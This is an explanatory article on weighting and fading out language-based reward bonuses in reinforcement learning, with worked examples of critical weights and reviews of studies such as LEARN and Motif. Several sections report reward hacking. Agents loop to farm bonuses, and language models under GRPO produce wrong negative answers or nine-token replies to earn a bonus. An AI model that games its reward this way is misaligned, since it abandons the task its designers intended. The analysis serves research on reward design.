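# Weighting and fading out language-based reward bonuses in reinforcement learning

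## What is a language bonus, and why is it weighted or faded out?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm, receives numerical rewards based on the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. A language bonus is an extra reward computed from language, for example from how well the agent's play matches the instruction "climb down the ladder". Designers add it to the task's own reward because that reward often comes too rarely to learn from. They multiply the bonus by a weight, and often shrink that weight during training, because the bonus is only meant to help the agent learn the task.

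### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action using its policy, usually a neural network that takes a state and outputs a probability for each action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In practice, most researchers discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 now. The sum of the discounted rewards is called the return.

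The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its current policy. The advantage of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action in s and then follows the policy, minus V(s). A positive advantage means the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state.

Policy-gradient training works directly with advantages. The agent plays for a while and estimates the advantage of each action it took. The training algorithm then shifts the network's parameters so that actions with positive advantage become more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. Then the agent plays again. (In "actor-critic" versions, a second network, the critic, learns the value function while the policy, the actor, does the acting.)

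Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else. Until the agent reaches the goal by chance, every return is 0. A critic trained only on zeros predicts 0, so every estimated advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing. If success requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random play succeeds only about once in a million attempts.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes learning under such sparse reward as close to a random walk through the network's parameters, and uses this to estimate how much intermediate rewards could speed up learning. The time a random walk needs to cover a distance D grows roughly as D². If the distance is split into k equal legs, each with a reward at its end, the total becomes k × (D/k)², which is D²/k. In the paper's version, splitting a task into sub-tasks cuts the expected time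 by at most a factor equal to the number of sub-tasks. The argument assumes that the sub-tasks mark out a path to the goal. This is a strong assumption, and most of the paper is about rewards for which it fails.

The gain can be large when the assumption holds. In *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a small scenario from the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents earn reward only for producing marines, which first requires workers, supply depots and barracks. After 90 million steps, an agent with that reward alone made about 5 marines per game. An agent that also received a bonus for completing commands such as "build a supply depot" made over 30.

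### The combined reward and its schedule

The standard recipe is a weighted sum:

R_total = R_ext + λ · R_lang

Here R_ext is the extrinsic reward, which defines the task, R_lang is the language bonus, and λ is the bonus's weight. The agent trains on R_total, but its designers care about extrinsic return, the discounted sum of R_ext alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) includes this mismatch in its definition of reward shaping (the general name for adding a helper reward), with training on the combined reward and evaluation on the original one. A policy with the highest possible extrinsic return is a task optimum, and the concern is that the best policy for R_total may not be one.

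A schedule makes λ a function of training time, λ(t). The simplest schedule decreases λ linearly to zero. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) uses this schedule, λ(t) = 1 − t/T over T training steps, to train language models on problems with checkable answers. Its bonus rewards correct answers that resemble an expert's, but a bonus based on an instruction could use the same schedule.

A schedule can also follow the agent's progress instead of the clock. Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), in *LaGEA*, have a model that reads images and text write a short critique of each attempt by a simulated robot. They turn the critique into a bonus, and lower its weight as the robot's success rate climbs. (Their weight has a floor above zero, so it shrinks without vanishing.)

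### How language becomes a number

Someone has to turn sentences into R_lang, and the method matters later, because each one makes its own kind of mistake.

One option is a classifier, a network that takes an instruction and a stretch of behaviour and outputs the probability that they match. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) uses one in a system called LEARN, described in full below.

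Another way to create a language bonus is to collect a language model's preferences. The designer shows the model many pairs of captions describing game events and asks which event in each pair is better. A much smaller network then learns a score r for each event, fitted so that the probability of preferring a to b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). The agent is trained with that score as its bonus, without using the language model again. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) did this for the dungeon game NetHack in *Motif*.

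The remaining method measures similarity between a suggested subgoal and what the agent just did. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used it in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. It goes like this:

- A language model reads a description of the agent's surroundings and suggests a few goals, such as chopping a tree.
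- The agent acts, and a captioning function describes the result in words.
- A text encoder turns the caption and each goal into vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 1 for sentences with similar meaning.
- If the highest of these similarities exceeds a threshold, the agent receives it as reward. Otherwise it receives 0.

Each goal earns reward only once per episode (one play-through). Du and colleagues found this rule essential because without it the agent can keep achieving the same goal. They used the bonus mainly for pretraining, a phase with no extrinsic reward. Waytowich and colleagues compared the command directly with the game state, without a caption, using a network that maps both into one vector space. When the distance between the two vectors falls below a threshold, the agent receives a bonus and moves on to the next command.

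### An early worked case: LEARN

LEARN, from 2019, has language components that are primitive by current standards. It is still worth studying in detail because Goyal and colleagues tested the same learner with and without a language bonus on many tasks, and they chose the bonus's weight by an explicit procedure.

The setting is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for its sparse reward, with rooms full of ladders, ropes, skulls and keys. The training data came from 20 recordings of human play, cut into 2,708 three-second clips. For each clip, paid crowdworkers wrote the instruction they would give a friend. Filtering left 6,870 descriptions of very mixed quality. One is just "wait", and another is "ladder dwon and running this away".

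The classifier represents the player's behavior with an action-frequency vector instead of screen images. This vector lists the fraction of time steps the player spent on each of the game's 18 actions. A clip of someone jumping left gives high values for the jump and left actions, but the vector doesn't record the order of the moves. For positive examples, Goyal and colleagues paired a vector with the description of the same clip. For negative examples, they paired a vector with another clip's description, or a description with a random vector. The trained network outputs two probabilities, p_R for "related" and p_U for "unrelated".

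During reinforcement learning, the system recomputes the vector f_t from the agent's actions so far in the episode and uses it to compute a score, φ(f_t) = p_R − p_U, which lies between −1 and 1. The bonus is the discounted change in that score, γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1}), so the agent is rewarded when its mix of actions starts to fit the instruction better and penalized when the fit gets worse. This is potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

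They defined 15 tasks and collected three descriptions of each. In each task, the agent had to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and it received an extrinsic reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, for 500,000 time steps per run. To choose λ for each task, they tested the candidate values on the other 14 tasks, along with three ways of encoding the sentence. They ranked the settings on each of those tasks by the area under the curve of successful episodes against time steps, then used the setting with the best average rank.

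Agents with the bonus completed an average of 1,529 successful episodes in 500,000 steps, 69 percent more than the 903 completed without it (the figure in the paper's abstract is 60 percent). They reached 903 successful episodes after about 358,000 steps. They learned significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on 1, and no differently on 3. Goyal and colleagues also froze each final policy and ran it for 10,000 more steps. The policies trained with the bonus succeeded significantly more often on 8 tasks, with no significant difference on the other 7.

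The bonus slowed learning on one task, where the descriptions included "Jump once then down" and the classifier's output matched the descriptions poorly. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the word "jump" caused the problem, because people use it for jumping on the spot, jumping left and jumping right, which are three separate actions in the game. On another task, two descriptions mentioned going down a ladder, but a crowdworker left this out of the third, "move to the left and go under the skulls". With that description, the bonus discouraged moving down, which the task required, and the speed-up disappeared.

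Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) improved on LEARN's result in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* by giving the classifier the game's frames in order instead of action counts. Their agent reached about 1,760 successful episodes on the same 15 tasks, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN. However, Huang and colleagues found that LEARN's approach succeeded only on individual sub-tasks, and that the agent struggled when they scaled the approach up to the full game.

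### Why tune a weight that cannot change the goal?

Oddly, Goyal and colleagues searched for the best weight λ for the LEARN bonus even though they had proved that the bonus doesn't change the optimal policy.

Multiplying the bonus by a constant λ gives γ(λφ(f_t)) − λφ(f_{t−1}), which is the same kind of bonus with λφ as the score, so the proof covers every constant λ. All the candidates in the search therefore had the same best policies, so the search was for faster learning, as measured by the area under the learning curve, and not for a way to preserve the goal.

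According to *EvIL* (2024), a paper on imitation learning, potential-based shaping affects how fast training converges to the optimal policy but not how good that policy is. The size of the speedup depends on details that the proof of an unchanged optimal policy doesn't cover. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whether the agent can use the bonus while it explores depends on its initial value estimates and the size of the external rewards. If an initial estimate is badly wrong and the bonus is tiny by comparison, the bonus will hardly affect what the agent does.

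Faster learning also explains how a bonus that doesn't change the optimal policy could produce better final policies on 8 tasks. The theorem is about the best possible policies, but the experiment compared the policies agents had learned after 500,000 steps, and an agent that learns faster has improved more by then.

The weight λ can affect how fast an agent learns without changing its goal, but this depends on the special form of the bonus. There is no proof that this holds for a raw similarity score or a fixed reward for each completed command, so with those bonuses λ may affect both the speed and the goal.

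### Why fade the bonus?

There are two reasons to remove a bonus once it has done its work.

The bonus may reward the wrong behaviour. In Crafter, Du and colleagues found that 66.5 percent of the goals for which their agent collected reward were sensible and achievable, while 32.4 percent went against common sense. Huang and colleagues tested similarity-based rewards by negating the instruction, reversing the recorded behaviour or cutting off half of the recording. The scores stayed high even though the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction. They also found that rewarding the wrong behaviour damaged learning more than failing to reward the right behaviour. This is plausible because a missing bonus leaves the agent with the sparse reward it already had, while a mistaken one teaches it behaviour it then has to unlearn. In their experiments, agents with language-based rewards often did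 worse than agents with only a bonus for novelty.

The agent may also pursue the bonus for its own sake, even when the bonus measures something real. In the classic case, which Bahrpeyma recounts and which did not involve language, Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998 gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal. Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem with a language-based bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents settled on the easiest actions that earned the bonus, such as moving in one direction, and neglected the harder, well-timed ones. The problem is worse when the bonus arrives more often than the task reward. The bonus can arrive at every step and the task reward perhaps once per episode, so Chowdhury and colleagues warn that the dense signal can overpower the task reward.

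Both problems matter least at the start of training, when the agent has almost nothing else to guide it and a bonus that is right two-thirds of the time may well beat random play, and most at the end, when the agent can reach the goal unaided and the bonus can only mislead it. This is why a λ that starts high and falls is appealing. Whether it works depends on how large λ can be before the best policy for the combined reward stops being optimal for the task, what a schedule that ends at zero guarantees about the final policy, and how much of the behaviour learned under the bonus persists after the bonus is gone.

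## At what weight does a bonus change which behaviour is best?

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, if the bonus has a small enough weight, the best policy for the combined reward is still optimal for the task. Above a critical weight, a policy that is worse at the task becomes the best one, because the extra bonus it collects outweighs the extrinsic return it gives up.

### Calculating the critical weight

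Let E(π) be the extrinsic return of a policy π from the starting state, and B(π) its bonus return, the discounted sum of the language bonus before λ multiplies it. The best policy for the combined reward is the one with the highest E(π) + λB(π). A suboptimal policy π therefore overtakes a task optimum π* when

E(π) + λB(π) > E(π*) + λB(π*)

If π earns no more bonus than π*, this is false for every weight. If π earns more, rearranging gives

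λ > (E(π*) − E(π)) / (B(π) − B(π*))

The numerator is the extrinsic return that π loses, and the denominator is the bonus return that it gains. Every suboptimal policy that earns more bonus than the task optimum has such a ratio, and the smallest ratio is the critical weight. If there are no such policies, every weight is safe. Potential-based shaping is safe at every weight because it gives all policies the same bonus return from a given start state.

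In a finite problem, the critical weight is positive because it is the smallest of finitely many positive ratios. At any bonus weight, at least one best policy picks a fixed action in each state, so only policies of that form need checking. With A actions and S states, there are at most A^S of them. Each suboptimal one loses a positive amount of return, so its ratio is positive. This argument requires the state to include whatever the bonus depends on. For LEARN, that is the agent's actions so far in the episode, and for a once-per-episode bonus, it is whether the agent has already collected the bonus.

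If several policies tie for the highest extrinsic return, π* in the formula should be the one with the most bonus, because any positive weight makes it the best of them. For example, suppose two three-move routes reach the goal and earn the same extrinsic return, but one passes a ladder that earns a bonus. Even a weight of 0.0001 makes the ladder route better, and taking it loses no extrinsic return.

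### A room that pays the agent to stay

Suppose the agent starts in a blue room and the instruction mentions the blue room, so the agent receives a raw bonus of 1 for each step it begins there. The task is to leave the room and reach a goal, which takes three moves and gives a reward of 1 on the third. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent leaves at once, only its first move begins in the room, so it earns the bonus once. The goal reward arrives two steps after the first move and counts for 0.9² = 0.81, so the total return is 0.81 + λ. If the agent stays forever, it never earns the goal reward, but its bonus adds up to λ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10λ. Staying loses 0.81 of extrinsic return and gains 9λ of bonus return, so it is better than leaving when λ is above 0.81/9 = 0.09.

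There are other options, such as waiting for a while and then leaving. An agent that waits n steps first has a total of

10λ + 0.9^n × (0.81 − 9λ)

When λ is below 0.09, the bracket is positive and each step of waiting lowers the total, so leaving at once is best. When λ is above 0.09, the bracket is negative and each step of waiting raises the total, so staying forever is best. At exactly 0.09, all the options return 0.9. The critical weight is therefore 0.09, and no weight makes a moderate wait the unique best choice.

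With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever earns 100λ and the goal is worth 0.9801, so the critical weight falls to 0.9801/99, or about 0.0099. In general, the critical weight is γ(1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. If a designer raises the discount factor to 0.99 to help the agent plan further ahead but leaves λ at 0.05, which was safe before, staying in the room becomes the best policy.

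This happens because the agent receives the goal reward once but can keep collecting the bonus. If the agent could remain at the goal and receive a reward of 1 on every step there, the critical weight would equal the discount factor, γ. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) has a theorem covering this more favourable case. The task reward is 1 on every step that ends in a goal state, and the designer may give any reward up to some limit below 1 on the other steps. However close to 1 that limit is, a high enough discount factor ensures that the best policy ends up at the goal. The theorem doesn't cover the many tasks that end when the agent succeeds.

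### Why repeated bonuses are more dangerous than one-time bonuses

Now suppose the agent can receive the bonus only once and must take a detour to collect it. The direct route reaches the goal on the third move and earns no bonus. The detour earns the bonus on its second move and reaches the goal on the fifth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route has a return of 0.81 and the detour has a return of 0.9⁴ + 0.9λ = 0.6561 + 0.9λ. The critical weight is (0.81 − 0.6561)/0.9 = 0.171.

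That is only about twice the critical weight in the room, and it also falls when the discount factor rises, to about 0.02 at 0.99. The important difference is in what happens above the threshold. The agent that takes the detour gives up 19 percent of its extrinsic return (2 percent at a discount of 0.99) and still reaches the goal. The agent in the room gives up everything. Increasing λ further doesn't make the detour any worse, because once the agent has collected the bonus, the goal is the only reward left. (A one-time bonus can still ruin the task if the agent has to go somewhere from which it can't reach the goal.)

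Du and colleagues give each bonus only once per episode, which avoids the more dangerous kind of bonus, one that an agent can collect repeatedly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a boat-racing agent that had no such rule. It went in circles, like the simulated cyclist, and kept collecting the same items without ever finishing the race.

In a similar case, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to program reward functions for small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time. With their discount factor of 0.99, stepping forward forever is worth up to 0.02 × 100 = 2, more than a single goal reward of 1.

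The low success rate isn't strong evidence by itself, since agents without a bonus succeeded only 2.3 percent of the time on this task. The circling is better evidence, because the agent collected a lot of reward while failing. Wang and colleagues also point out that one-time bonuses for milestones can change which route is best, as in the detour above.

### Problems with no critical weight

The argument for a positive critical weight relied on a finite list of policies. A robot that chooses how hard to push has a continuous range of actions, so the smallest ratio may be zero.

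Suppose an agent makes a single decision, in which it chooses a number a. The extrinsic reward is −a², so the best action for the task is 0. The bonus is a, with weight λ, so the combined reward is −a² + λa. Setting its derivative, −2a + λ, to zero gives a best action of λ/2. The extrinsic reward there is −λ²/4, which is λ²/4 below the task optimum.

Every positive weight changes the best action. An action a > 0 loses a² in reward and gains a in bonus, so its ratio is a²/a = a, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. But small weights cause only a small loss. With λ = 0.1, the best action is 0.05 and the loss is 0.0025, and halving λ divides the loss by four.

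This happens because the extrinsic reward is flat at its peak, so a small departure from the optimum barely lowers it. If the extrinsic reward were −|a|, which has a sharp peak at 0, the best action would stay at 0 for every weight below 1, even though the actions are still continuous. For a robot, a bonus with a small permanent weight (like the floor in LaGEA) may therefore slightly reduce extrinsic return without visibly changing the robot's behaviour.

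### How much extrinsic return can a bonus cost?

There is a bound on the loss that holds for any problem with discounting and a bounded bonus. Let π_λ be the best policy for the combined reward. It does at least as well on that reward as the task optimum does, so

E(π*) − E(π_λ) ≤ λ × (B(π_λ) − B(π*))

If the bonus on each step lies between a minimum and a maximum, then two policies' bonus returns can differ by at most the range divided by (1 − γ). The loss of extrinsic return is therefore at most

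λ × (maximum bonus − minimum bonus) / (1 − γ)

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) proves the same result for a bonus of constant strength that can be positive or negative, where the range is twice the largest bonus.

The bound needs no knowledge of the task, so it is often very loose. In the room, with a discount factor of 0.9, it equals 10λ:

| λ | Best behaviour | Extrinsic return lost | Bound on the loss |
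|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Leave at once | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | Leave at once | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | Stay forever | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | Stay forever | 0.81 | 5.0 |

At a weight of 0.05, the bound allows a loss of more than half the goal's value, although the true loss is zero. At 0.50, it allows a loss of 5, although the agent can lose at most 0.81. The bound is close to the true loss only for weights just above the critical weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound becomes 100λ, which exceeds the goal's value for any weight over 0.0098. The bound can therefore show that a tiny weight is nearly harmless, but a large bound is not evidence of harm.

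### Why a reported weight means little alone

A weight such as λ = 0.1 tells readers very little about how strong a bonus is unless they also know the sizes of the bonus and the goal reward. In the room with a discount of 0.9, the critical weight is 0.09 when the goal reward and the bonus are both 1. With a goal reward of 10, it would be 0.9. If the goal reward were 1 but a language model scored the agent's progress from 0 to 100 and gave the room 100, the critical weight would be 0.0009.

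The critical weight also depends on how often the agent receives the bonus. If a designer saves money by consulting the language model only on every tenth step, the critical weight in the room rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1 at a discount of 0.99. A longer task lowers the critical weight. If reaching the goal took 100 moves instead of three, the goal would be worth less at the start, and the critical weight would fall from 0.0099 to about 0.0037. Long episodes also give the agent more time to collect bonuses. Ignoring discounting, a per-step bonus adds up to 50λ over 50 steps and 1,000λ over 1,000, while the reward for reaching the goal stays the same.

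Normalisation is harder to spot because it happens inside the training code. Dividing the combined reward by one constant is harmless, since it scales both parts equally. But Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, divides by a different number for each prompt. It samples a group of responses to the prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

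Suppose none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct, but one earns the bonus. Its reward is λ and the others get 0. After GRPO's normalisation, its advantage is √7, about 2.65, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.001, so the size of a positive weight makes no difference on such a prompt. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue that no fixed weight is safe under GRPO when the training data includes hard problems.

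In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a related distortion. With two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.7071 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so satisfying both objectives counts no more than satisfying one. They instead normalise each reward separately and add the results, which doubles the advantage in the second case. Separate normalisation also keeps a reward with large raw values from dominating the other. *Two is better than one* (2026) observed this problem when summing two rewards on different scales before normalising, with one reward dominating the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

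However, normalising the two rewards separately also changes the bonus's weight. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) warns that separate normalisation can alter which of two attempts ranks higher. If σ_ext and σ_lang are the standard deviations of the two rewards, the weight in the original units becomes λ × σ_ext/σ_lang. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 1 in half of its attempts and succeeds at the task in 1 percent of them. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so the effective weight is 0.2λ. If the agent later succeeds in half of its attempts and still earns the bonus as often, the effective weight is λ. It has grown fivefold as the agent improved, even though the designer held λ constant, whereas annealing would have reduced it.

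Normalisation can also prevent a bonus from fading naturally. A curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for events that a learned model predicts badly, shrinks as the model improves. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, rescale such a bonus by its standard deviation in each batch, and report that with a fixed weight the rescaled bonus stays roughly constant throughout training. They tried fixed weights from 0.1 to 2 and found that performance varied a lot between grid-world tasks. Their own method adapts the weight during training and also multiplies the bonus by 0.001, so an adaptive weight of 1 is an effective weight of 0.001.

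### What happens when researchers vary the weight

Li and colleagues tested several bonus weights on language models solving mathematics problems. The main reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The bonus was 1 for a negative final answer, a deliberately bad signal because only about 5 percent of the correct answers are negative. The experiment shows what happens when a reward that is easy to earn competes with one that is hard to earn, though the bonus isn't language-based.

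Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was trained with bonus weights from 0.1 to 0.5. At every weight, nearly 100 percent of its answers ended up negative, though this took longer with smaller weights. Only 2 to 3 percent of its answers were correct, compared with 31 percent after training on correctness alone.

Whether a bonus weight of 0.1 was safe depended on both the model and the bonus. With that weight on the bonus and 0.9 on correctness, the larger Qwen3-4B solved 61.6 percent of problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4 percent without the bonus. With equal weights, it solved 4.1 percent. When the bonus instead rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens, a weight of 0.1 reduced the larger model's score to 21.3 percent, and its responses averaged nine tokens.

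Whether the bonus changes which behaviour is best depends on how often the model can solve the problem. A correct answer earns 0.9 and a wrong negative one earns 0.1, so a model that could solve every problem should never prefer the bonus. But if its honest attempts succeed with probability ρ, switching to negative answers loses ρ of correctness and gains 1 of bonus, so the critical weight relative to correctness is ρ. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, the critical weight is 0.05. The experiment's relative weight was higher, at 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so negative answers earn more on such a problem. GRPO's normalisation strengthens the incentive to answer negatively in groups with no correct answers. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, models often pursue the easy one whatever the weights.

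Li and colleagues had more success when they gave the bonus only for correct answers. With the brevity bonus, the larger model solved 58.1 percent of problems, and its responses were 44 percent shorter than after training on correctness alone.

Pham and colleagues varied the weight of another bonus not derived from language, which rewards actions that were common in the agent's own best episodes. They scale the bonus by the average size of the game's rewards, so at a weight of 0.5 the bonus on any step is at most as large as the average reward. On a set of ten Atari games, the median score as a percentage of human performance was 152.6 with no bonus and 153.8, 154.1 and 156.6 at weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. It fell to 143.9 at a weight of 1 and 99.5 at a weight of 2.

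The small rise means little, because repeating the runs at a weight of 0.5 with different random seeds gave differences from no bonus ranging from −43 to +51 points. The fall at a weight of 2 is only slightly larger than the largest fall in those repeats. The weight also declines to zero during each run, so the sweep measures how much a strong early bonus disrupts learning and can't locate the weight at which the best behaviour changes.

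The best weight in other studies ranges from 0.01 to 1.0, so a weight copied from one study to another can be off by a factor of 100. For a novelty bonus in DoorKey-5×5, Wang and colleagues found 100 percent success at a weight of 0.01, but 14.8 percent at 0.1 and 4.5 percent at 0.5. *FSA-GRPO* (2026), which trains speech recognition models to use examples, did best at 0.04 and worse at 0.08. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) recommends 0.1 to 0.3 for a curiosity bonus in agents that process images and text. In *ExTra* (2026), a novelty bonus for language models' solutions worked best at 1.0 and did substantial harm at 5.0.

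There is less evidence from language-based rewards. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm with a vision-language model's verdict on whether an episode succeeded, plus an exploration bonus on every step. The weight multiplies the verdict, so the bonus is more likely to dominate when the weight is low. At a weight of 1, the bonus did dominate, and the arm learned poorly on a faucet-opening task. At 50, it learned that task well but became unstable on a task that involved sliding a plate sideways. A weight of 10 worked on both.

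## When is the language a hint, and when is it part of the task?

Above the critical weight, a bonus reduces extrinsic return. Whether that reduction is a mistake depends on what the language is for. An instruction may be advice about how to earn the extrinsic reward, a choice among solutions that earn it equally well, or a requirement that the extrinsic reward leaves out. Annealing the bonus removes requirements as well as mistaken advice.

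### One instruction, three roles

Suppose a delivery robot gets an extrinsic reward of 1 for bringing a parcel into a house and a language bonus for following the instruction "ring the bell". Ringing first takes two extra moves. The numbers are the same as for the detour above, so ringing is the better policy when λ is above 0.171.

The instruction might be advice from someone who believes the door stays locked until the bell rings. If the door is open, the robot doesn't need the detour to the bell. With a weight below 0.171, going straight in is still the best policy, though a tiny weight wouldn't have helped the robot much if the advice had been right. With a larger weight, the robot keeps ringing the bell unnecessarily. Annealing λ to zero removes the reward for ringing, so the mistake doesn't affect the final objective.

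The resident may instead want a warning before a robot comes in, while the extrinsic reward covers only the parcel. Every weight below 0.171 then fails, because the robot gets more reward by skipping the bell. A larger weight works, but it adds two moves to each delivery. Annealing fails however large the initial weight, since λ eventually falls below 0.171. So 0.171 is an upper limit on the weight if the instruction is advice, and a lower limit if it is a requirement. The rewards are identical in both cases, so the designer can't work out which applies without knowing what the instruction was for.

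Finally, suppose the house has two equally close doors and the resident prefers the front one. Any positive weight makes the front door the best choice, and using it adds no distance. A large weight is risky only if the doors stop being equally close. For example, if a parked car blocks the short way to the front door, the robot will take a long detour to reach it. Annealing the weight to zero makes the doors equally rewarding again, so the robot has no incentive to abandon the front door, or to return to it if its policy drifts.

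In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) used language to make this kind of choice in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. One common convention is that a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep this card". The reverse convention works equally well. Hu and Sadigh asked GPT-3.5 which actions fitted an instruction describing one of the conventions, and turned its answers into a probability for each action. They then added λ times the logarithm of that probability to the agent's estimate of the action's value, so the language influenced the choice of actions directly rather than through a reward.

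The resulting agents scored 23.78 and 23.92 out of 25 in self-play, compared with 23.96 for an agent trained without language. They relied mostly on the type of hint in their instruction, even though Hu and Sadigh reduced λ as training progressed. This is plausible because a player who abandons a shared convention alone loses points, so the game's scoring favors keeping it. The language mattered most to human partners. Ten people averaged 18.7 points with an agent whose instruction they had read, 7.8 with an agent whose instruction they hadn't, and 9.8 with the agent trained without language.

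### How Motif turned preferences into reward

Motif, a 2023 system, trains an agent with a bonus based on a language model's preferences, and that bonus served several purposes at once. Its language model, Llama 2, is weak by current standards, but later work has kept the same basic design.

In NetHack, the game it plays, the player explores a dungeon that is different every time, fighting monsters and looking for stairs down. About 10 to 20 percent of screens carry a short text message, such as "You find a hidden passage." Klissarov and colleagues collected about ten million observations from agents that were learning to maximise the game's score. From these they formed 500,000 pairs and asked the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) which message in each pair showed more progress. The model could also answer "none". The prompt told it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for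 instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

One of the messages with the highest learned reward was "The door opens." Opening a door is valuable because of what may lie behind it. Klissarov and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory and compare them to a value function, since the agent gets them now for progress it will probably make later. This can greatly speed up learning, because the agent doesn't have to discover that doors lead to new rooms.

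It is also dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved that rewarding a useful step even slightly can produce the worst possible policy. Their example has three states:

- The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- It then reaches an intermediate state, which costs it 1 per step. It can stay there or move on.
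- Moving on takes it to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on averages a reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose a designer changes the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the goal's, because reaching that state is progress. Under the new reward, always moving on averages about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The best policy for the new reward is therefore to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

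The example requires that the agent can't reach the goal often and can stay indefinitely at a useful but unrewarding place. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in Montezuma's Revenge that met both conditions. An agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung because the reward model rewarded it for being close.

Motif adjusts its rewards so that repeating this kind of loop adds little reward. It first rescales the learned scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sets every score below the median to zero. It then divides each reward by the cube of the number of times that message has appeared in the episode. The second "The door opens." is worth an eighth of the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. Even if the agent opened doors forever, the total would never exceed about 1.2 times the first reward.

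When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to use weapons and armour that its action set didn't support. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, saw a similar effect with a simplified version of Du and colleagues' similarity bonus. When they applied the same correction, the bonus was competitive on NetHack, but without it the agent's success rate was zero on all three tasks they tried.

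### What the language added to the score

Motif adds the two rewards with separate coefficients, α₁ for the language reward and α₂ for the extrinsic reward. Only their ratio affects which policy is best, so the weight λ is α₁/α₂. α₁ was 0.1. When the task was to maximise the game's score, α₂ was also 0.1, so λ was 1.

Klissarov and colleagues found that an agent trained on the language reward alone got a higher score than one trained on the score itself, and that an agent trained on both did better still. They then varied the extrinsic coefficient. The score was highest with a coefficient near 0.1, the same as the language coefficient. Larger values lowered the score until it matched that of the agent trained on the score alone.

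Putting more weight on the score could lower it because none of these agents was close to the best possible policy for scoring. The agent trained on the score alone rushed down the dungeon to collect points and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on language alone fought more, gained experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both used these skills to go deeper, though it died sooner than the language-only agent. Here the language worked as a hint, and giving it too little weight lost the benefit.

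The same reward also encouraged agents to spare their pets, which the score doesn't. A NetHack player starts the game with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog, and most human players would consider sparing it part of playing well. But the agent scores points for killing it, and a dead pet can't take kills that would have earned the agent more points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4 percent of cases. Agents trained on the language reward did so in 33.4 percent of cases, with a large spread (±25 percentage points), and still got a higher score.

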